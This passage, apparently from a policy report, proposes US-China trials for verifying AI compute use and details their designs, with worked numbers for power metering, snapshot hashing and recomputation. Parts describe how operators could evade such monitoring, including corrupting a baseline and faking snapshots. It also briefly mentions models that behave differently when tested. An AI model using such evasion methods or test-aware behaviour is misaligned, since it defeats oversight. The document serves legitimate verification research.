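| Renting a Chinese company more than about 760 H200s in a third country | License, case by case | Depends on the data that the company sends abroad |
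| Sending chips more advanced than the H200 to China | Barred under current policy | Irrelevant while the American bar lasts |
| Working in closed areas of nuclear weapons laboratories | Barred without a waiver | Barred without high-level permission |

The law therefore does not forbid a small trial. Two teams could run the same public model on their own machines, publish everything and compare the results without applying for a US license. They could not, on their own authority, take their instruments into each other's facilities, the step that made the 1988 experiment remarkable.

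### Export controls during the 1988 experiment

The United States did not relax its embargo on the Soviet Union to make the nuclear experiment possible. Throughout the 1980s, Western countries kept advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The US and Soviet governments agreed to the experiment that December. Reagan signed a law punishing the Toshiba subsidiary on 23 August 1988, six days after the joint test in Nevada.

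Technology controls had earlier kept an American seismograph out of the Soviet Union. They were still in force in 1988, but by then the US president wanted the instruments delivered.

The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union did not need American bombs to take part, and the American measuring cable did not help it build better bombs. In an AI trial, the machines under test may be the same ones the United States is trying to keep from China. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for better chips as a condition of taking part.

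So far the two governments have kept export controls separate from their AI talks. When they opened their AI dialogue in September, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. China continued the talks anyway. That is encouraging, although admitting American engineers to a data center would be a much bigger concession for Beijing than talking about AI.

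### Accusations of copying, diversion and spying

There is plenty of evidence that each side expects the worst of the other. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, among them the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The alleged method is distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

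American officials also worry about chips that reach Chinese users indirectly. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a California server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 but not Aivres. Over about two years, Aivres exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they served customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Reporters called this a loophole rather than smuggling because it was apparently legal, whereas a Super Micro co-founder has been indicted.

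There are also spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Chinese national. Bessent said the subject did not come up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November.

China has its own complaints. Its regulator questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in the H20 chip, and officials accuse the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

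These accusations are evidence of general hostility more than of any danger in the trial itself. Distillation requires access to a good closed model, which a company's paying customers already have over the internet. A trial with a model that anyone can download would offer nothing to distill, and if each side used its own chips, the trial would not transfer any.

Spying is the more serious worry, because a visitor to a data center may learn about its layout, security and staff. But Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that Washington needs dialogue to see where Chinese AI is going, what has failed and where its vulnerabilities lie.

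This is a good argument to make to Americans but a very bad one to make if the Chinese might hear it, because Chu speaks openly of exploiting the vulnerabilities. In the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s, too, anything one side learned could later look like theft to the other. A purpose-built room with ordinary equipment would reduce this problem.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the proposed incident alerts did not require strategic trust first, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable. The same is true of verification, which would be pointless between countries that trusted each other. But distrust can also keep countries from using a mechanism they have agreed on. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts by phone.

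American officials already inspect some exported goods in China. BIS checks that the approved buyer still has them, and under a 2004 understanding China's commerce ministry has helped arrange the visits. These visits have often been slow and contentious, and they enforce only American law. But China has tolerated them because its companies wanted the goods, which suggests that Beijing's objection to foreign inspectors depends on what it gets in return.

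### Limits that neither government wants

President Trump opposes new AI rules. The day before his September summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He often says that the country that leads in AI wins, and that regulation would help China overtake the United States. After the summit, Greer confirmed that it had brought no specific new AI developments (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

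Xi, by contrast, called at the same summit for AI to remain "under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same contrast in November. But Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, so the contrast does not show that China wants binding limits and only Washington stands in the way.

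Chinese officials also suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should also slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook full of containment provisions.

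The reaction was harsh, but it had some basis in the essay. If a slowdown began while chip controls stayed in place, the United States would preserve its lead. A verification trial proposed by people who favor both will look to Beijing like a step toward that outcome, however neutral the instruments are.

A trial would not commit either country to limits, and it could go ahead without a treaty in view. Seismologists tested ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban long before there was one. But the two governments would still need a reason to hold a trial. Reagan had a treaty to get ratified, whereas nobody in the US or Chinese government has said what an AI experiment would be for.

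Officials may be more flexible than their leaders' statements suggest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes discussions that continued while Trump rejected guardrails in public. Within two days of his remark, he and Xi had agreed to what CBS News called a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Bessent, the two presidents went a little further, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement.

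The agreement is a limit in a sense, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. It is also an especially poor subject for a first experiment. Inspectors would need to look inside command systems that both countries guard more closely than any data center, and they could not tell from a log of an officer pressing a button whether the officer had time to think. The agreement is useful mainly as evidence that Trump will accept a joint statement about AI when it requires little of him and does not mention regulation.

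A trial could still serve a purpose that neither president would call a limit. Reliable records would make incident warnings easier to believe. The United States might want better evidence of how Chinese buyers use licensed chips, and China might want proof that those chips send no data to Washington. These interests are real but modest, and they favor two different experiments.

### The political price

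The risk for a Washington official who approves a trial grew sharply in November 2026, when the House committee published who had received permission to buy American chips. Companies usually expect their license applications to stay confidential. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all appear on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Any official who signed a license for a joint trial would have to assume that Congress might publish it too.

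The pressure comes from both parties. A Republican chairman released the license records, while House Democrats want documents about Megaspeed, a company at the center of a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes lawmakers' concern that officials mishandled that investigation. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the new rule on remote access as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Even a harmless visit by Chinese engineers could become the subject of a hearing, and the Cox Report shows that a hearing can damage a technical exchange.

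Still, the administration has not stopped cooperating with China altogether. After the records came out, Bessent said that no further chip restrictions were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it did not prevent their agreement on military AI. An administration can evidently tighten controls and cooperate in the same week, and it may even find cooperation easier to defend just after tightening them.

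Who wrote the rule is more promising than what it contains. The Commerce Department issued it, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so the officials who would negotiate a trial are close to those who now shape the export rules, and they could write the necessary exception themselves.

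Political risk in China is harder to observe because no committee will publish an official's decisions. But the espionage law is vague and an accusation of helping the Americans could end a career, so scientists and company managers have good reason to be cautious. Permission has to come from someone senior enough that nobody below needs to fear the consequences. Contact has some support near the top of the foreign policy establishment. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing in September that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI and should build up their dialogue.

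Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, thinks a formal AI agreement may be nearly impossible but also unnecessary, because Trump and Xi need only create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Such an acknowledgment would probably be enough for university researchers to compare methods openly, but it would not be enough for a scientist to take a network tap through Chinese customs.

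### What only the leaders can change

Few of the obstacles are absolute. A first experiment does not need to use Blackwell chips in China or take place inside a nuclear weapons laboratory, which present policy rules out. Nor does it need either country to offer a secret military system or an American company to send its best closed model to Beijing, both of which are hard to imagine.

Careful design can deal with much of the rest. A public model removes the fear of copying, open publication removes most of the need for American licenses, and invented data avoids China's privacy rules. If each side also uses its own chips, export controls hardly apply, although American participants would need a clear answer from BIS about Huawei hardware. But these choices make a trial less realistic, so it can show less about whether the two countries would tolerate checks on machines that matter to them.

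The experiment's design cannot provide permission to take instruments into the other country's facility, or protection for the people who do it. Both have to come from national leaders. China would need to give written authorization that its security services will respect, and the United States would need to grant licenses or waivers and have a president willing to defend them before Congress. Trump and Xi could do this without changing any law, but neither has yet given a reason for wanting to. The law therefore does not make a trial impossible, and the argument that it is impossible exaggerates the danger, but that argument is largely right about the lack of political demand.

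## Possible designs for a first experiment

A first experiment could range from two laboratories publishing their results side by side to American engineers measuring a training run inside a Chinese data center. The table compares four designs, ordered from least to most demanding. Published proposals cover parts of these designs, and the other details are illustrative.

| Design | Who takes part | Chips | What crosses a border | What both sides learn | What it cannot show |
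|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national exercises | Research teams working separately in each country | Each team's own | A public protocol, test records and results | How often a method catches false records | Whether the instruments that make the records are honest |
| Tests of the same open-weight model | Two testing teams that exchange records directly | Each team's own, such as Nvidia H200s and Huawei Ascends | Questions, answers, random seeds and hashes | How far honest results differ between American and Chinese chips | What else the machines were doing |
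| A joint test rack in a third country | Engineers from both countries and a local institute | Some from each country | Servers, instruments and people | Whether both sides can build one instrument and fail to break it | Whether either would accept it at home |
| Reciprocal visits | Both governments, with a company or laboratory as host | The host's own | Instruments, specialists, hashes and a small sample of data | Whether the methods work in a rival's building, and whether the host can tolerate them | Whether a country has secret data centers |

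### Parallel exercises

The least demanding design follows Daley's idea of short, parallel rounds of testing. He wants government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists to find out what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it warns. They would disclose their funding, repeat each other's tests and publish confidence intervals.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a similar approach called "AI safety in parallel". The two countries would exchange warnings and good practices to help each make its own AI safer. The proposal focuses on dangerous capabilities, but the same arrangement would also work for checks on data centers.

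Each team grades its own work in this design, a weakness the teams can fix by setting each other's tests. For example, the American team could prepare 1,000 records of a model's answers, falsify 50, and send the set to the Chinese team with a hash of the answer key. The Chinese team would mark the records it considers false. The American team would reveal the key only after that. The Chinese team would send a set of its own in return.

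If the Chinese team finds 46 of the 50 false records, its detection rate is 92 percent. With so few false records, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 81 to 98 percent. If the team also wrongly marks 3 of the 950 honest records as false, its false-alarm rate is about 0.3 percent, though the true rate could be almost 1 percent. Both teams would then have comparable figures without anyone having to travel between the two countries.

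This would not strictly be a joint verification experiment, because neither side would measure anything the other was doing. Bucknall and colleagues call such parallel work "coordination" and reserve "collaboration" for joint activity.

### One model on two kinds of chip

In the next design, both teams run the same open-weight model, which anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would do, although a smaller model would be cheaper to start with. Each team gives the model the same 10,000 questions, with the same random seeds, and sends the other team a hash of its answers before seeing the other team's answers. The teams then exchange answers and re-run a sample of the questions.

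The experiment would mainly measure how much honest answers differ when one team uses Nvidia chips and the other uses Huawei's. Karvonen and colleagues found that their method of checking answers became less sensitive when honest runs came from two kinds of chip. Too narrow a tolerance for rounding would make an honest Chinese operator look like a cheat, while too wide a tolerance would let a cheaper version of the model pass unnoticed. Fitting the tolerance only to Nvidia chips would repeat the mistake of using the Nevada formula for explosions in Kazakhstan.

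Once the teams know the normal differences, each could secretly answer some of the questions with a compressed copy of the model and see whether the other team notices. But an operator could pass this test while training something else on other machines.

The closest published proposals concern safety tests. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange methods for model evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests a working group to explore what China means by its proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. The American and British AI safety institutes have already run a joint testing exercise, but the two countries are allies and had far less to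 fear from each other.

### A shared rack in a third country

Engineers from both countries could instead build one installation together, perhaps at a research institute in Singapore. Harack and colleagues' neutral data center is a much larger version of this idea. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that countries have good reason to develop verification technology together, because they all benefit when everyone adopts the same standard.

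A rack with eight Nvidia chips and eight Huawei chips would be enough to begin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000, so the hardware would be cheap for either government. Getting export licenses could take longer than building the rack.

The shared room would help most with methods that need a trustworthy baseline. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes software that learns what the declared work looks like from the electric current a chip draws, then flags anything that looks different. For example, it could reveal that an operator is training a model on the spare capacity of chips that are also running inference. An operator can corrupt the baseline by running the hidden training while the software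 is still learning, but this becomes much harder if both sides are present when the baseline is recorded.

Both sides could also attack the finished system. In one earlier study the paper cites, detection fell to 43 percent against a diluted, low-cost form of training. In another, it fell to between 48 and 88 percent, although adding a further test restored it to at least 98 percent. Engineers whose job is to design such evasions would probably find more.

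Joint work would not remove the risk of a backdoor in the AI chips themselves. And even if a government let its engineers work on a rack in Singapore, it might not let foreigners attach the same instruments to a cluster in Virginia or Guizhou.

### Reciprocal visits

The design closest to the 1988 experiment would have each side measure a declared workload in the other's building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the hardware. It suggests that the United States slow its own AI development and then offer China a reciprocal audit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes "trial data centre audits and inspections" in its plan for an international agency. It predicts that the agency will consist of American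 allies and exclude China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

Both proposals are for inspections that enforce rules, but a trial could be much smaller. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and would change with the equipment.

**The agreement.** The two governments first agree on the claim: for 72 hours, 64 named chips did nothing but train model M on dataset D. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that speed. Three days are 259,200 seconds, so the total is:

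64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 6.6 × 10²¹ operations

The trial run would use about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so this is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on 158 billion tokens of text. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development and begin monitoring at 10²² operations. The trial run is about two-thirds of that size. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 600 times as many as the trial run.

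Each host uses its own chips. If a Chinese chip performs 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the Chinese host needs 80 of them to reach the same total. China could use licensed H200s instead, but AsiaOne quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while the country builds its own chips. Results from a trial on Huawei hardware would therefore be more relevant to the machines China is likely to use later.

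The agreement also sets the tolerance for rounding, the number of checks and the data that may leave the building. It names the visiting engineers and gives them written permission to attach their instruments. Neither government may cite a result as evidence of a violation.

**Inspecting the instruments.** The two sides apply MacArthur and colleagues' random-selection procedure to ten identical sets of network taps and power meters. The guests use one set and take two home to dismantle. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft.

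For the re-runs, the host offers several eight-chip servers of the same type as those in the cluster, and the guests choose one. They can't examine the inside of its chips, so they need another way to find out whether they can trust its results.

The host hands over a hash of the code and data, and also commits to the starting weights and the exact order in which the model will read the text. The hash alone is not enough because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, two honest training runs with different random starting points end with different weights, and both are valid. From a known starting point, a few training steps give the same result each time, apart from rounding.

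Before the three-day training run begins, the cluster performs a calibration job of known size for one hour while the guests read the meter. During the run, the host saves a snapshot every minute and immediately gives the guests its hash. Each snapshot contains the 7 billion weights and two running averages for each weight, which the training software needs to continue the run. At four bytes per number, a snapshot takes up 84 gigabytes. The 4,320 snapshots fill about 360 terabytes of the host's storage, but their hashes total only about 138 kilobytes.

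When the run is over, both sides contribute random numbers to choose 300 one-minute segments, so neither can steer the choice. For each segment, the sealed server loads the snapshot from the start of the minute, repeats about nine training steps and compares the result with the next snapshot. Eight chips take about eight minutes to repeat one minute's work by 64 chips, so 300 checks take 40 hours. The segments don't depend on each other, so four servers could check different segments at the same time and finish in ten hours. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that a similar method also lets several machines share the checking.

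Because the model and data are public, the guests can also take ten of the segments home on a disk and re-run them on their own computers. If they find a mismatch that the host's server did not, something is wrong with the server or the tolerance.

**Two estimates.** The host calculates the total from its training log and gets 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. The guests use only the meter. Suppose the calibration hour took 9.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and 40 kilowatt-hours, and the run took 2,950 kilowatt-hours. The guests' estimate is then:

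(2,950 / 40) × 9.2 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.8 × 10²¹ operations

If the meter method is accurate to within 10 percent, which is Lucid Computing's target, the true figure lies between 6.1 and 7.5 × 10²¹. Each side seals its estimate before seeing the other's.

**Comparison.** The two estimates differ by about 3 percent, so the meter supports the host's figure. It cannot rule out a small amount of hidden work, because its margin of error equals the output of about six chips. At full speed the chips could have performed 1.7 × 10²² operations, so the declared run left up to 10²² unused, which is Scher and colleagues' threshold for monitoring. In practice the chips lose much of that capacity while waiting for data, but a second job could run in those gaps, and detecting it would require the taps and the current readings as well as the recomputation checks.

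**Destroying the data.** After the experiment, the two sides keep the hashes, the list of verdicts, the estimates and the ten public segments. The host destroys the remaining snapshots, the detailed power readings and the recorded traffic while the guests watch. The host also destroys the instruments the guests used, because they might have stored data. The guests take home the other two sets, which were never connected to the cluster.

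### One false declaration

If both hosts told the truth, the trial would show only that honest declarations pass. So each host performs the three-day run twice, and the governments agree in advance that one of each host's two declarations will be false. The host's own attack team decides which one, writes down exactly what it falsified and gives the guests a hash of the document. The specialists who check the declarations know only that one, both or neither of a host's declarations could be false.

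In the false run, the chips spend 43 of the 4,320 minutes training a different harmless model, and the host invents the missing snapshots. This diverts about 1 percent of the computing, or 6.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is a tenth of the smallest diversion the power meter could detect. Recomputation is more likely to detect it, because a random sample of 300 segments should contain about three of the false ones and has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one.

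The specialists record their verdict before the host opens its sealed document. The joint report then compares the two:

| Outcome | Verdict before the seal is opened | What the joint report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Run B, minute 2,914: the re-run does not match the snapshot | The host had falsified that minute |
| Miss by chance | Run B: 300 minutes checked, no mismatch | The sample contained none of the 43 false minutes |
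| Miss by the method | Run B: 300 minutes checked, no mismatch | The sample contained three false minutes, and all three passed |
| False alarm | Run A, minute 1,120: the re-run does not match the snapshot | The host had declared Run A honest, and a repeat on another server matches |

A team can miss the false run because of bad luck with its sample or because the method failed, and the two look the same until the host opens the document. If the cause was bad luck, the remedy is a larger sample. If the method failed, either the tolerance is too wide or the host has found a way to trick it. Even if the method never fails, there is about a 9 percent chance that at least one country's team will miss the false run through bad luck. The governments should say so beforehand, because otherwise the press will report such a miss as evidence that cheaters can beat the method.

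False alarms could cause more trouble. If a mismatch appears in a minute the host listed as honest, a chip may be faulty or the host may have cheated more than it agreed to. Engineers can look for a fault and repeat the calculation, but if they find nothing, the report should list the mismatch as "unexplained". A country has little to gain from cheating with a harmless model in a trial without penalties, so an innocent explanation would usually be more believable than under a treaty.

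Four runs are far too few to estimate the rates of misses and false alarms, so the trial should also count results for individual minutes. Once the document is open, the server can re-run all 43 false minutes. If it catches all of them, both sides can be 95 percent confident that it catches more than 93 percent of falsifications of that kind. If 300 honest minutes produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks of honest minutes without an alarm, or roughly seven complete runs.

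### What a harmless model leaves out

A small model trained on public text would expose almost no secrets to the visiting team, apart from what they could learn about the building and its chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expects transparency about strategic capabilities to remain difficult in the near term and names verification as one of the obstacles (Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). This is a good reason to start with a model that has no strategic importance.

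But the same choice makes the trial easier than real verification. A company with a secret training method could not hand over its snapshots, and it might not want to reveal how many weights they contained. Its cluster might have 100,000 chips, run dozens of jobs at once and break down several times a day. Its government might try much harder to cheat. A successful trial would show that the instruments work on an ordinary job in a room the host has prepared, but it would give little evidence that they work on secret projects at the frontier.

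The organizers could recover some of the lost realism by planting harmless secrets. Before the run, the host would choose several, such as a random 100-digit number stored on a server and the length of an unannounced pause in the work. The guests' analysts would then try to infer them from everything they are allowed to see. If they find the length of the pause but not the number, the host knows that the power readings leak timing and that the seal on the data held. The test measures leakage directly without putting either side's important secrets at risk.

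### Who could go first

University teams could carry out the parallel exercises and the tests of an open-weight model soonest, since they can use their own machines. Chinese teams would still need political backing. At a Brookings discussion in October, Kyle Chan said an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily. American academics need less permission than Chinese ones, but their results also carry less weight with their government.

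The two countries' safety institutes would be a more natural pair, although they are poorly matched. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more experience of testing advanced models than any other civilian agency. According to Asia Society, CAISI has no power over companies, which cooperate voluntarily. China's AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions, and Beijing has not given any single body clear responsibility for evaluating the most advanced models. In both countries, most of the people who understand the tests cannot authorize a visit.

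In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. If that instruction also covered a joint trial, the Chinese side would learn about an embarrassing result only if Washington chose to release it. The trial would therefore need a written promise to publish the results before testing began.

A company could supply the machines and engineers that the institutes lack. Its involvement might also make China more likely to consent. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster said in a post that the United States must first prove that any rules are equally effective against its own companies, and suggested third-party audits, according to the Center for American Progress. An American company that offered to host the first visit would partly meet this demand. The US government had reportedly proposed that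 laboratories in both countries "police themselves", which would involve less outside checking than Beijing seemed to want.

Reciprocal visits would require both governments to take part from the start and their technical staff to join soon after. Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva channel disappeared mainly because it relied on diplomats and White House officials, whose institutions had neither technical expertise in the most advanced models nor authority over them.

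An experiment in which both countries test the same open-weight model best fits the official dialogue's current agenda. Bessent said in November that the two sides would share ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests of a public model is a straightforward way to do that. At the October discussion, Sheehan also suggested sharing findings on models that behave differently when they recognize a test, a problem that both countries' evaluators face.

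Officials might do better to call the work an exchange of testing methods than a "joint verification experiment", which is an arms control term. Brookings has argued against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the October audience that arms control was not a suitable framework for now. The two teams could then add two steps to an ordinary safety test, hashing the model and re-running each other's answers. This would let them try out verification without putting a new subject on the agenda.
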